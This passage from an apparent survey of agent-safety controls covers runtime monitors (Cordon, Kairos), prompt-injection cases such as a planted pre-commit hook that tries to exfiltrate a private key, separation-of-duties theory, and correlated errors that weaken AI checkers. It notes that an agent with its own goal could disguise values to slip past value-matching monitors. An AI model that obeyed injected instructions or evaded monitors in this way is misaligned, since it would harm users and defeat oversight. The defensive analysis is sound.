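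Cordon's developers built the 45 cases themselves by crossing nine types of defense with the five risks. They also built the adapted defenses, which imitate existing products. The cases break the rules that Cordon enforces, so a perfect score shows only that the prototype works as designed. Each type of defense seems to have faced only its own five cases, so the 14 is a total across nine defenses, and a company that ran several together might have stopped more. The tests did not include an attacker who adapted to Cordon.

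The suite also contains only harmful tasks, although the argument about indistinguishable histories concerns pairs of harmful and harmless ones. A gate that blocked everything would also have scored 45. Results on subsets of two standard benchmarks suggest that Cordon doesn't obstruct ordinary tasks. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the agent completed 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On Terminal-Bench, it completed all of them either way. But neither benchmark pairs risky tasks with similar harmless ones, so we don't know how often Cordon would wrongly block a harmless task that resembles a risky one. It seems fair to take the 14 and the 45 as a demonstration that the gap exists, but not as a measure of its size.

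Cordon's effect on running time depends on whether the wait for approval is counted. Without that wait, tasks under Cordon took 24.6% to 27.9% less time than with no defense. With it, the average task time rose from 25.6 seconds to 31.4 (22.7%) when the tester approved every request, and fell to 23.6 seconds when the tester rejected the risky ones. Token use fell by 23.6% to 28.4%. The paper's explanation is that Cordon cuts unsafe runs short, but that can't fully explain the savings, because token use was lowest when the tester approved everything. Savings on 45 risky tasks are also weak evidence about ordinary work. Cordon's own operations took up 22% to 23% of the running time, excluding approval waits, and that share may be a better guide to how much it would slow ordinary tasks.

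Cordon's rollback worked well in a small test of five scripted failures, each run three times. It undid the failed step in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, left no stray changes, and let the task resume in all 15 trials. Two ordinary ways of reverting files with Git, the version-control tool, left a median of 73 differences behind, and the task never resumed correctly. A more thorough Git cleanup succeeded in 12 of 15 trials. Cordon has to do extra work before any failure, because it keeps records as the agent works. It took 179 milliseconds to get from the failed step to the resumed task, compared with 100 to 111 for Git.

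### Kairos and the system boundary

Cordon protects only what passes through tools that declare what they read, write and send. It either rejects a tool that cannot declare this or records its use as a breach of the boundary. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., October 2026) puts the boundary further out, around a small virtual machine that runs the agent. The machine's only exits are a file channel, a network channel and the user's terminal. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts the agent has just written all reach the monitor as file operations and network requests. The agent needs no modification, and it cannot bypass the monitor unless the virtual machine's isolation fails.

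The monitor can release an action, refuse it or defer it. Suppose a web page tells a coding agent to install a *pre-commit hook*, a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Plenty of legitimate projects use such hooks, so refusing would break honest work, but releasing the write could leave an attacker's script in place. Kairos stages the write and lets the agent carry on. When the agent saves its work, the hook runs and tries to send out the user's private key. The monitor refuses that request. A separate language model that decides the deferred cases, which Hempel and colleagues call the oracle, then discards the hook. The decisive evidence did not exist when the agent wrote the file. (In general, a monitor that can hold actions back can enforce strictly more policies than one that must allow or block on the spot.)

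Because Kairos runs outside the agent, it can monitor what goes in and what comes out but not how the agent turned one into the other. It therefore has to re-establish its labels at the boundary by matching values. It keeps a list of values from trusted sources, such as the user's request. When the agent tries to make a payment, Kairos trusts the account number only if it matches a value on the list, ignoring spaces and capitalization. An account number from an emailed bill matches nothing, so Kairos defers the payment. For secrets, it searches outgoing data for pieces of text from sensitive sources.

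On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, Kairos cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. With Kairos, the GPT-4.1 agent completed 85.1% of its ordinary tasks, about the same as the 82.7% it completed with no defense. A strict version that refused everything Kairos would have deferred was not measurably safer and completed only 42.7%. In a test with a weaker agent model, an attacker that rewrote its injections over six rounds succeeded in 8.8% of attacks, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent.

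These figures measure the policy and the oracle more than the boundary. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so Hempel and colleagues connected Kairos through an adapter that passed along the name and arguments of each tool call. In real use, Kairos would have only raw files and requests, which give it less information. They also observe that no existing benchmark builds an attack from individually legitimate steps. Cordon's cases arguably do, but there is still no neutral test of the failure both systems are meant to prevent.

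### Lineage through a paraphrase

If a program summarizes a log, the runtime can record which file the program read. If the model instead reads the log and writes a Slack message in its own words, nothing outside the model shows which parts of its context shaped the message. One of Cordon's rules requires lineage to survive this kind of rewording, but *Cordon* does not report how often the recorded links match the real influences.

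One way to guess which inputs influenced an action is to assume, as in Biba's low-water mark policy, that everything the model has read influences everything it does afterwards. This misses no influence, but Hempel and colleagues expect that it would defer nearly every action after the first untrusted input, which for an accounts-payable agent is the first invoice. Matching values, as Kairos does, produces far fewer deferrals but fails when the agent changes a value before using it, for example by spelling a key backwards. Provenance rules in a logic language such as Datalog inherit any mistakes in the guess.

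How much this matters depends on why the agent misbehaves. An agent that has followed a planted instruction will usually copy the attacker's account number unchanged, and matching catches that. Kairos's design assumes that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise values. A model with a goal of its own might well disguise them, and Kairos then guarantees only that nothing leaves the virtual machine without a decision by the monitor, though that decision may be wrong.

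### Live replies, long tasks and concurrent agents

Staging suits actions whose results the agent doesn't need. An agent can put an email in the outbox, get a stand-in reply that the message is queued, and carry on. It can't do this with a request for a supplier's current price, because its next step depends on the answer. Kairos has to decide immediately whether to allow such requests, based on the evidence so far, and it handles every ordinary web page fetch this way. Mohammadi and colleagues let reservations go through at once, so that the agent gets a real confirmation, and cancel them if the task later fails. The hotel then has a booking that may be cancelled, and it may charge a fee.

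Some tasks can't run as a single transaction. An agent that orders gloves, waits for the delivery and then pays must send the order weeks before the payment, so it has to commit the two steps separately. A harmful combination of actions can then be split across two commits that each pass their own validation. To detect it, the system needs a record that persists after the first transaction ends.

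Long tasks are also less likely to succeed when many actions are on hold. In open-ended tests of Kairos, tasks that continued past a single held action kept 90% of their usual success rate, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%, because later steps relied on results that did not yet exist. If the monitor then refuses a held action, the model's context still contains the stand-in reply, so Kairos has to tell the agent that the action never happened. Guo and colleagues similarly add a description of the restored state after a rollback. They leave the agent's memory unchanged because a failed attempt may hold useful lessons.

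The final release can also fail halfway. Suppose a transaction ends with a bank transfer and a notice to the supplier. The runtime has to send one first, and if the other then fails permanently, the task is neither committed nor aborted. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software above the tools can prevent this, because the bank and the mail server would have to support a joint commit. Their system retries a few times, then stops and reports which effects it released. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires policy to authorize each irreversible action explicitly before release. *POLAR* (2026) works out how to reverse an action before it is approved, so the approver can see whether it can be undone.

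Concurrent agents raise the problem of isolation. Two agents with separate shadow copies can each stage a payment for the same unpaid invoice, a kind of double payment that Clark and Wilson left to the database software to prevent. Locking the invoice only during each call doesn't help, because the other agent can act between the first agent's read and its write. In a four-agent simulation by Mohammadi and colleagues, such locks allowed about five conflicting changes per run. Locking for the whole task prevented the conflicts but made agents wait, even when they were working on different orders. Their own method lets a transaction commit only after earlier work on the same records has finished, and aborts it if something it read has since changed. It produced no conflicts in 100 runs and almost no waiting.

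But those agents finished quickly. If a transaction has to wait until Monday for a manager's approval, every later transaction on the same records has to wait too. Cordon locks the files it is about to change, and the Kairos prototype allows only one open set of held actions at a time, so neither is ready for a busy department.

Pausing for approval can create duplicate actions. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested what happens when several processes resume the same paused run at once. The action awaiting approval usually ran once for each process, so a manager's approval of one payment could result in several. The fix was to have each process claim the approval in a shared record before doing anything else, so that only the first to do so could proceed.

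## Rules that divide a task among several parties

A task divided into stages still needs rules for who may carry out each step. Separation of duties provides them, once somebody has decided which duties to separate. Clark and Wilson left that decision to whoever certifies the system. Control AC-5 in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, leaves it to the organization, which must identify and document the duties that need separating and set access permissions to match.

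A gate can enforce such a list only if the company writes it as exact rules. Several different rules are called "separation of duties", and some of them would let the fictitious supplier through.

### Five forms of the rule

*Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) collects the forms of separation of duty that earlier researchers had proposed. It represents the history as a three-dimensional table of principals, actions and objects, where H(u, a, o) means that principal u has performed action a on object o. A *role* is a named set of permissions that a company gives to some of its principals. For example, the receiver role allows a principal to record deliveries, and the approver role allows a principal to approve invoices.

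- *Static separation*: no principal ever belongs to both roles.
- *Dynamic separation*: a principal may belong to both roles but may not have both active at the same time.
- *Object-based separation*: a principal may have both roles active but may not act twice on the same object. So u may act on o only if H(u, a, o) is false for every action a.
- *History-based separation*: a principal may act more than once on an object, but may not perform every action in the task on the same object or collection of objects. If the task consists of actions a₁ to aₘ, no u may have H(u, a₁, o), H(u, a₂, o) and so on up to H(u, aₘ, o).
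- *Approval by k of n*: an action on o goes ahead only after at least k different members of a group of n have approved o.

Under static separation, the agent that records deliveries can never approve an invoice, so it cannot carry out the fictitious-supplier scheme alone. The gate needs no history to enforce this and only has to check the role lists when somebody changes them. The drawback is that static separation also forbids harmless combinations of duties. Nash and Poland, in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, describe a purchasing department where clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorize payment. In practice, an idle officer helps with data entry when invoices pile up, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one. Static separation would forbid this help, even though an officer never verifies an invoice that he entered himself.

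Dynamic separation is a looser rule that does very little against fraud. An agent can open a session as receiver, record a false delivery, close the session, and open another as approver. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri conclude in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* that such rules do not seem to enforce separation of duties at all. They limit the damage from any one session, which is worthwhile but a different goal. The ANSI standard for role-based access control confusingly calls these rules "dynamic separation of duty".

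Static separation has a similar gap when roles change. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob places an order, loses the permission to order, and then gains the permission to pay. He never holds both permissions at once, but he can now pay for his own order.

Nash and Poland recommend object-based separation, which closes both gaps for a single invoice. In their design, each invoice carries a label with one slot for each transaction type. A slot contains "not permitted", "not yet executed" or the identity of whoever executed that transaction. Before a transaction runs, the system checks that the user may perform that type of transaction, that its slot is open, and that the user's identity appears in no other slot. If somebody later changes the invoice, the system can reopen the affected slots so that the earlier checks have to happen again.

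However, the fictitious-supplier scheme also involves supplier and delivery records. A rule applied to each object separately stops the agent from paying an invoice it approved, but still lets the agent register the supplier, record the delivery and approve the invoice, because those are actions on three different objects. An honest second agent then finds an approved invoice that matches a delivery record and pays it.

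A history-based rule can cover the whole collection of records. But the general definition forbids only doing *everything*, and an agent that has registered the supplier, recorded the delivery and approved the invoice has left the payment to somebody else. The useful history-based rules are about particular pairs of steps. Simon and Zurko give a set for purchase orders:

1. Any member of the creators' team may create an order.
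2. A member of the approvers' team may approve an order if another member of the creators' team created it and this approver has not already approved it.
3. Any member of either team may ship an order that has a creator and two different approvers.

The same person can create some orders and approve others. The second rule also fixes the sequence, since nobody can approve an order before it exists. The third rule lets even the order's creator ship it, because three people have taken part by then.

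That third rule includes an approval by two of n, in which any two approvers will do. Nash and Poland describe a device with a stricter requirement. The RGL250 was a hand-held unit that produced authentication codes for payment instructions between banks, and several thousand were in use when they wrote. It recognized up to twelve authorizing officers, divided into a Green team and a Yellow team. Each morning, managers activated one or two officers from each team, and every instruction then needed one Green officer and one Yellow officer. Two Greens were not enough. Because the active officers changed from day to day, a dishonest pair could not count on being on duty together. (The clerks who typed in the instructions never logged in, which breaks Clark and Wilson's rule E3. The officers were accountable for checking the clerks' work, and auditors accepted this.)

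### Steps and approvers attached to the invoice

A paper form carries its own history in the signatures on it. A database usually keeps that history somewhere else, in an audit log. Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, proposed attaching it to the record again. A *transaction control expression* lists the steps an object must go through and who may perform each one. For an invoice, a company might write:

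```
enter • intake agent;
match • purchasing agent;
2: approve • manager = 2, supervisor = 1;
pay • payments agent;
```

Each line names a step and the role that may perform it, and the semicolons put the steps in order. The third line calls for two votes, so either one manager or two supervisors can approve. Unless the expression provides otherwise, a different party must perform each step. As the work proceeds, names replace roles:

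```
enter • Agent 12;
match • Agent 31;
2: approve • manager = 2, supervisor = 1;
pay • payments agent;
```

Suppose Agent 12 also belongs to the payments role and later tries to pay this invoice. The gate rejects the payment because Agent 12 is on the first line, though it may still pay other invoices. Once somebody pays the invoice, the expression becomes a complete history of it.

The notation can also require the same party to perform a later step. *Implementing Transaction Control Expressions by Checking for Absence of Access Rights* (Ammann and Sandhu, 1992) repeats an example from the 1988 paper in which the same project leader must request a purchase and agree to the finished order. The lines for these two steps share a marker to show this requirement.

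This works because an invoice goes through only a few steps. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, calls such objects transient, and calls objects that may go through any number of steps, such as accounts, persistent. A company couldn't require a different clerk for every debit to an account, since an account may have hundreds of debits and the company only a few dozen clerks. Sandhu therefore lets persistent objects change only as a side effect of a step on a transient one. The expression on each voucher then controls who can cause a debit.

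The account still has a short history of its own, including who created it, so the system can stop that person from approving checks drawn on it. The same method works for the fictitious-supplier scheme, which involves several objects. If the supplier record includes which agent registered it, a rule can bar that agent from every step on that supplier's invoices, so no agent can both invent a supplier and process its invoices.

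Ammann and Sandhu point out that dynamic separation of duties depends on a right being absent, whereas older access-control systems grant access because a right is present. For example, a clerk may issue a check only if no record shows that the same clerk prepared the voucher. Older systems did not provide a way to test for this, and an agent's access token has the same limitation because it lists only what the agent may do.

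Strict rules also cause trouble when staff are away. At lunchtime, the only authorizer present may be the person who verified the invoice. If staff have to wait for someone else, Nash and Poland warn, they will borrow each other's passwords. They suggest letting a second authorized person rerun the earlier step and replace the first person's name with their own, as if crossing out a signature and signing again. Sandhu goes further and would let the second person take over the step without redoing the work, which is convenient but seems a poor idea for agents. An agent that can obtain another agent's name on demand could satisfy the rule every time without a second check.

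### The Chinese Wall

A rule can also depend on what a party has already read. Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, formalized a practice of financial firms, where an analyst may not advise a company while holding inside knowledge of its competitor. In their model, every document belongs to one company's dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a *conflict-of-interest class*. A party may read a document in either of two cases:

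- it has already read from the same company's dataset, or
- it has read nothing from that conflict-of-interest class.

A new analyst may read any company's files first. Once she has read one oil company's files, she can no longer read another oil company's, though she may still read a bank's. Fixed clearances cannot express this policy because they either restrict her first choice or fail to impose the ban that follows it.

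The reading rule alone does not stop information from leaking between competitors. Suppose one analyst works with Oil Company A and a bank, while another works with Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first analyst copies Oil Company A's plans into the bank's dataset, the second can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore let a party write to a company's dataset only if it has no access to any other company's confidential information. Information that nobody can trace back to a company is exempt. The rule is severe, because an analyst with access to two companies' confidential files can write to neither company's dataset. It would almost immediately block an agent that keeps notes for several clients.

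The Chinese Wall protects secrecy, so it would not have stopped the fictitious supplier, but it does prevent harm from combining actions that are each allowed on their own. If a consultancy drafts bids for two competing glove suppliers, its agent may read either supplier's prices but not both.

Brewer and Nash also worked out how many people the policy requires. If a conflict-of-interest class contains five car makers, the firm needs at least five analysts, since no analyst may read files from more than one. Even five may not be enough, because choices that are each allowed can together leave work that nobody may do. For example, if all the analysts have chosen to read Oil Company A's files, none of them may read Oil Company B's.

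### Whether the available parties can finish

Separation of duties can cause the same kind of deadlock. The *workflow satisfiability problem* is to decide whether the steps of a task can be assigned to the available parties so that each party has permission for its steps and the assignment breaks no rule. Wang and Li, in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, call such an assignment a valid plan.

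A purchase might have four steps: ordering the goods, recording the delivery, approving the invoice and paying it. If three people may each perform any step, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible assignments. Requiring a different person for each step excludes all 81. With a fourth person there are 4! = 24 valid assignments, but there are none if any of the four is ill.

Suppose the company requires only that the payer differ from the orderer and from the receiver (the person who records the delivery). Three people can then divide the work in 36 ways, with three choices of payer, two of orderer, two of receiver and three of invoice approver. In half of the 36, the orderer and the receiver are the same person. That person could order gloves from a shell company, record a delivery that never came and post the invoice. An honest approver and an honest payer would find that the order, the delivery record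 and the invoice match.

If the company also requires the orderer and the receiver to differ, 3 × 2 × 1 × 3 = 18 plans remain. In each, the invoice approver also performs another step, since three people share four steps. The company has to decide which pairing it considers least risky.

Requiring a minimum number of people does not replace naming the pairs of steps that different people must perform. Li and colleagues give a sample policy for a purchase like this one that requires at least three people and bars the person who orders the goods from paying for them. With three people, that policy allows 30 assignments, and in six of them one person both orders the goods and records their arrival.

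Permissions further limit who can do each step. Suppose the three steps other than invoice approval must be done by three different people. Ana may order or pay, Ben may order or record deliveries, and Chloe may only record deliveries. The only valid plan is for Ben to order, Chloe to record the delivery and Ana to pay. If Ana places the order, she breaks no rule, but nobody can then pay for the goods. A gate that checks only whether the current step breaks a rule will let her go ahead. To avoid the deadlock, the gate must also check before each step whether the remaining parties could still finish the task.

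### How hard the problem is to solve

Wang and Li prove that workflow satisfiability is NP-complete (*Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Authorization Systems*, journal version, 2010). Every known general method for solving NP-complete problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Workflow satisfiability is NP-complete even when the only rules are that certain pairs of steps need different people. The proof turns a map-coloring puzzle into a workflow by treating regions as steps, colors as people, and each border as a rule that two steps need different people.

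The problem is usually easier in practice than the proof suggests. The proof uses puzzles with far more regions than colors, which correspond to workflows with far more steps than people, whereas real workflows usually have more people than steps. Wang and Li therefore analyzed how the running time depends on the number of steps, k, separately from the rest of the problem. If the only rules are that certain steps need the same person or different people, the running time may grow quickly with k but grows only linearly with the size of the rest of the problem.

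The number of assignments to try can be limited by the number of steps, however many agents the company has. An algorithm first combines any steps that need the same agent. If k steps remain, it sets aside every step that at least k agents may perform, because the other steps can use at most k − 1 agents and one will always be free. Each step not set aside has at most k − 1 candidates, which leaves at most (k − 1)ᵏ combinations. For five steps, that is 4⁵ = 1,024, compared with 312.5 million if the algorithm tried every assignment of fifty agents. Crampton, Gutin and Yeo (2012), in *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, improved the bounds and extended the result to more kinds of rule. *Bounded and Approximate Strong Satisfiability in Workflows* (2019) notes that most rules used in practice depend only on whether the parties are the same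 or different. Algorithms designed for such rules remain fast when there are few steps.

Rules about relationships between people make it harder to find a valid assignment of people to steps. A company may want to forbid someone from paying for what a close relative ordered, because relatives could collude more easily. Wang and Li show that when rules can use arbitrary relationships, there is very probably no method whose running time splits into one factor that depends only on the number of steps and another that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Trying every assignment may still be acceptable for four or five steps, but not for fifteen.

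Wang and Li also ask whether a task can still finish if up to t people are missing. When people may drop out partway through, this problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it in a class thought to be harder still. For a small team, the answer is easy to work out by hand. In a team of three equally authorized people, any two can finish if the only rule is that the payer differs from the orderer and the receiver. If ordering, receiving and paying need three different people, one absence stops the work. The stricter rule prevents more fraud but also stops the work more often. For agents, a single outage at a model provider could remove every agent that runs on its models.

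Li and colleagues study the related problem of checking, before any task begins, whether any k − 1 people in a company together hold all the permissions for a sensitive task. If they do, the permissions don't guarantee that at least k people take part. In their example, Alice may record deliveries and pay, while Bob may order and handle invoices. Neither can both order and pay, but together they can complete the whole task, so these permissions don't enforce a policy that requires three people.

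Checking whether a company's permissions force a task to involve at least k people is coNP-complete in general, but it is easy when k is small. To guarantee at least two people, the company checks that no one person has all the permissions the task needs. To guarantee three, it checks every pair of people in the same way, and a hundred people make only 4,950 pairs.

Companies more often declare certain roles mutually exclusive, because a computer can quickly check that nobody holds two of them. It is harder to show that these exclusions enforce the intended policy. Li and colleagues prove that this is coNP-complete even in the simplest case, where each exclusion covers two roles and the policy only has to stop one person from doing the whole task. They also show how to do the analysis with standard logic solvers, which work well in practice, and a company needs to repeat it only when the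 permissions attached to roles change. The analysis is worth doing because exclusions that look thorough can achieve nothing. For example, if a single role has all the permissions for a task, no exclusion between roles will stop someone with that role from doing the task alone.

Computing time should therefore not be an obstacle for an accounts-payable workflow with four or five steps. Choosing which pairs to separate and keeping the list up to date will probably take more effort.

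### When the parties are agents

Workflow research has long allowed for software that performs steps. *Algorithms for the workflow satisfiability problem engineered for counting constraints* (2015) describes steps triggered either by a person or by "a software agent acting under the control of a human". In the second case, the person in control could count as the party. It is less clear who the party is when an agent chooses its own steps, starts other agents and works for several people, so the rules have to define what counts as one party.

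If a gate gives an agent one role per run and keeps no record of the run afterward, the agent can record a delivery in one run and approve the invoice in the next. This is the same gap that dynamic separation has, and it can recreate Bob's case, in which he pays against his own order. The history must therefore stay with the invoice and the supplier record, and it must list each agent under an identity that lasts from one run to the next.

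A Chinese Wall should arguably treat a fresh run more leniently, because a company can delete an agent's context, whereas an analyst cannot forget Oil Company A's plans. If no notes, memory or files carry over, the next run has no inside information and could reasonably start with a free choice. This argument fails for invoice approval, because whatever led the agent to invent a delivery on Monday, such as a faulty instruction in its configuration, may still be there on Tuesday.

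*Delegation* raises a similar problem within a single run. Brewer and Nash warn against applying a Chinese Wall to each combination of a user and a process, because one person could then read both competitors' files by using two processes. An agent could do the same with two sub-agents. Simon and Zurko group all the principals that belong to one user into an "actor" and apply the rules to the actor. Administrators had to make sure themselves that the grouping was complete. This should be easier for sub-agents, because the harness that starts one can record its parent. The cautious rule is to count a sub-agent's actions as its parent's. For a Chinese Wall, the parent also counts as having read whatever the sub-agent reports back, and the sub-agent counts as having read whatever context it received.

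Agents often act under a user's login, though some have their own. In either case, the log can show two parties when a single agent or person was behind both steps. Suppose Ana and Ben use the same assistant, which acts under the login of whoever asked. It enters an invoice for Ana and approves it for Ben. The log shows two people, which satisfies the rule, but one agent did both steps. If the assistant instead has its own login, it might enter an invoice on Ana's instructions, which Ana then approves. The log again shows two parties, although Ana controlled both steps. To catch both cases, each log entry must name the agent and the person it acted for, and the rule must require both to differ between the two steps.

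Sandhu argued that when programs make the decisions to prepare, approve and issue a check, each step should have its own program, although some people had argued that a single program could do all three. He also wanted a rule that no one programmer may modify all three programs. For agents, this rule would have to cover prompts and configuration as well as code, since anyone who can edit the instructions of both the agent that enters invoices and the agent that approves them can commit fraud alone. The documents that agents consult also matter, and *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) includes a separation-of-duties rule in its system for approving them, but leaves agent identity, delegation and the authorization of tool calls to future work.

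Workflow satisfiability matters to a human department because staff are scarce. A rule that requires four different principals is easier to satisfy with agents because they are plentiful. But satisfying the rule is then much weaker evidence that four parties checked anything, unless the agents are independent in some stronger sense than having different names.

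## When a second agent counts as an independent check

A checker is independent of a maker if it is no more likely to miss a mistake because the maker made it. Separate names and logins don't establish this independence.

Suppose an agent prepares 10,000 invoices for payment and gets 5% of them wrong. (All figures here are illustrative.) An independent checker that misses 10% of errors stops 450 of the 500 bad invoices and lets 50 through, or 0.5% of the total. But a checker that tends to get the same invoices wrong as the agent might miss 60% of the agent's errors and let 300 through, or 3%. The same checker might still miss only 10% of errors from other sources, so a company that tested it on those would expect 50 bad payments and get 300.

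Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that judge the same claims. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both are wrong together is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

For independent errors ρ is zero, which leaves only the product. Applied to the invoices, with error rates of 5% for the maker and 10% for the checker, the formula gives:

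| Correlation between errors | Share of the maker's errors that the checker misses | Bad invoices paid, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50 |
| 0.26 | 44% | 220 |
| 0.38 | 60% | 300 |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 100% | 500 |

In the bottom row, the checker shares all of the maker's errors, so it catches none of them. The 60% in the example corresponds to a correlation of 0.38, and several studies of language models have measured correlations close to that.

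### A model checking its own work

The easiest checker to add is another call to the same model, often in the same conversation. For example, a user asks a coding agent whether the change it just wrote is safe to merge. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on this arrangement in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They presented the same action either as something the user had pasted into a new conversation or as the model's own earlier turn in the same conversation.

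Models rated the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve code that had followed a planted instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes scored the leak of a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation and at 0 in the conversation where the leak occurred. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. Telling a model that it had written something had little effect, so the bias seems to come from the structure of the conversation. The bias also shrank or disappeared when another model or a person had actually produced the action, so a company that tests a self-checking agent on a fixed set of examples will overestimate how well the agent checks its own work.

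A new conversation removes this bias but not the model's other tendencies. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images and then judge proposed answers in a fresh context, without being told which model had written them. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers. Across the six models, the odds of accepting their own errors were 2.3 to 8.5 times the odds of accepting other models' errors. Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much, because 79.0% of the new answers repeated the original mistake or one compatible with it.

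These were small models on hard images, so the rates are a poor guide to how a frontier model would do on an invoice. The direction of the effect is more informative because it held for every model. Whatever misled a model the first time, such as a smudged digit or an ambiguous line item, is still there the second time.

Evidence from written work is less clear. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and ran 900 review sessions. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, a fresh session scored 28.6% and a review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, a gap within the noise. The two kinds of review also differed in whether the reviewer saw the original request, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a new conversation.

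### Mistakes that different models share

Using a different model is the obvious next step, and current guidance points that way. COSO, which publishes a widely used framework for companies' internal controls, suggests in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) comparing outputs across independent models to detect inconsistency, bias or drift. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, summarizes Microsoft's guidance for cloud customers, which gives the example of a financial firm where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. One can measure whether two models from different companies are independent.

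In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, whereas random guessing among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Two models with no publicly stated relationship, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong.

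This measure matters most for a checker that redoes the maker's work. If two agents each compute an invoice total and a program compares the results, a mistake gets through only when both reach the same wrong total. This will rarely happen by chance, because an invoice total has far more possible wrong values than a multiple-choice question has wrong answers, but it can still happen if both agents misread the same line.

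A checker that only gives a verdict has a different weakness, a tendency to favor models similar to itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar pairs of models are, counting only agreement beyond what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. They then had nine models mark other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across 130 models, more capable models from different developers were also more similar to each other.

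The pattern persists in newer models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 of them from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 math problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Voting among these models can't solve those problems because none of them gave the right answer.

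Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of AI judges provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, using items that had each been labeled by 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from independent judges of the same quality. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9% of them.

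Mistakes in benchmark answer keys can explain part of this similarity in errors. When the key is wrong, good models will all give the true answer and be marked wrong. As models improve, these mistakes account for a growing share of the remaining errors, which would make better models' errors look more alike. Some of Chen's 17 problems may have faulty keys, and in Kohli's test "wrong" means only that a judge disagreed with most of the human annotators. Faulty keys probably don't explain everything, though, because they wouldn't make a judge favor models related to it after controlling for accuracy.

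Buying the checker from a different company helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of open-weight models within and across families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. In the invoice example, that would cut the bad payments from about 285 to 220. In their data, the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a company would do better to measure particular pairs than to choose by brand. Chen also found only slightly lower correlations across families than within them.

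Song's experiment is the best support for the guidance. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the flawed pieces, matched 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by Opus plus one by GPT-5.4 matched 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap outside model did no better than Opus reviewing its own work. Song could not verify the raw records behind Opus's reviews of its own work, and excluded one run whose origin looked doubtful.

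Shared errors also matter less when there are fewer of them. If a better maker errs on 0.5% of invoices and its checker misses 80% of those errors, 0.4% of invoices get through with an error, which is fewer than with the independent pair in the first example.

### Measuring the overlap

A company needs to know what share of the maker's own errors the checker approves. To estimate this, it can sample the maker's real output, have people find the errors using outside records, and count how many the checker approved. This is slow when errors are rare. If the maker errs on 1% of invoices, people must audit about 10,000 invoices to find 100 errors, and a measured miss rate of 10% could still be off by six percentage points either way.

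Gorbett and colleagues describe a test that needs no audited answers. Each model judges a statement and, separately, its opposite, such as "the invoice bills for more cartons than arrived" and "the invoice bills for no more cartons than arrived". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both accept both share an error. In their example, two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one. The test detects those 6 shared errors but misses the other 4, where both models accept only the false statement, because without audited answers this can't be distinguished from accepting only the true one. The test therefore gives a minimum count of shared errors, which can be close to zero for models that rarely contradict themselves, however many errors they share.

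### Evidence that comes from the maker

A checker that runs on an independent model, such as one trained by another company, still fails if the maker controls all the evidence the checker sees. When one agent writes all the records for a fictitious supplier, the records agree, so a checker that only compares them with each other will always miss the error.

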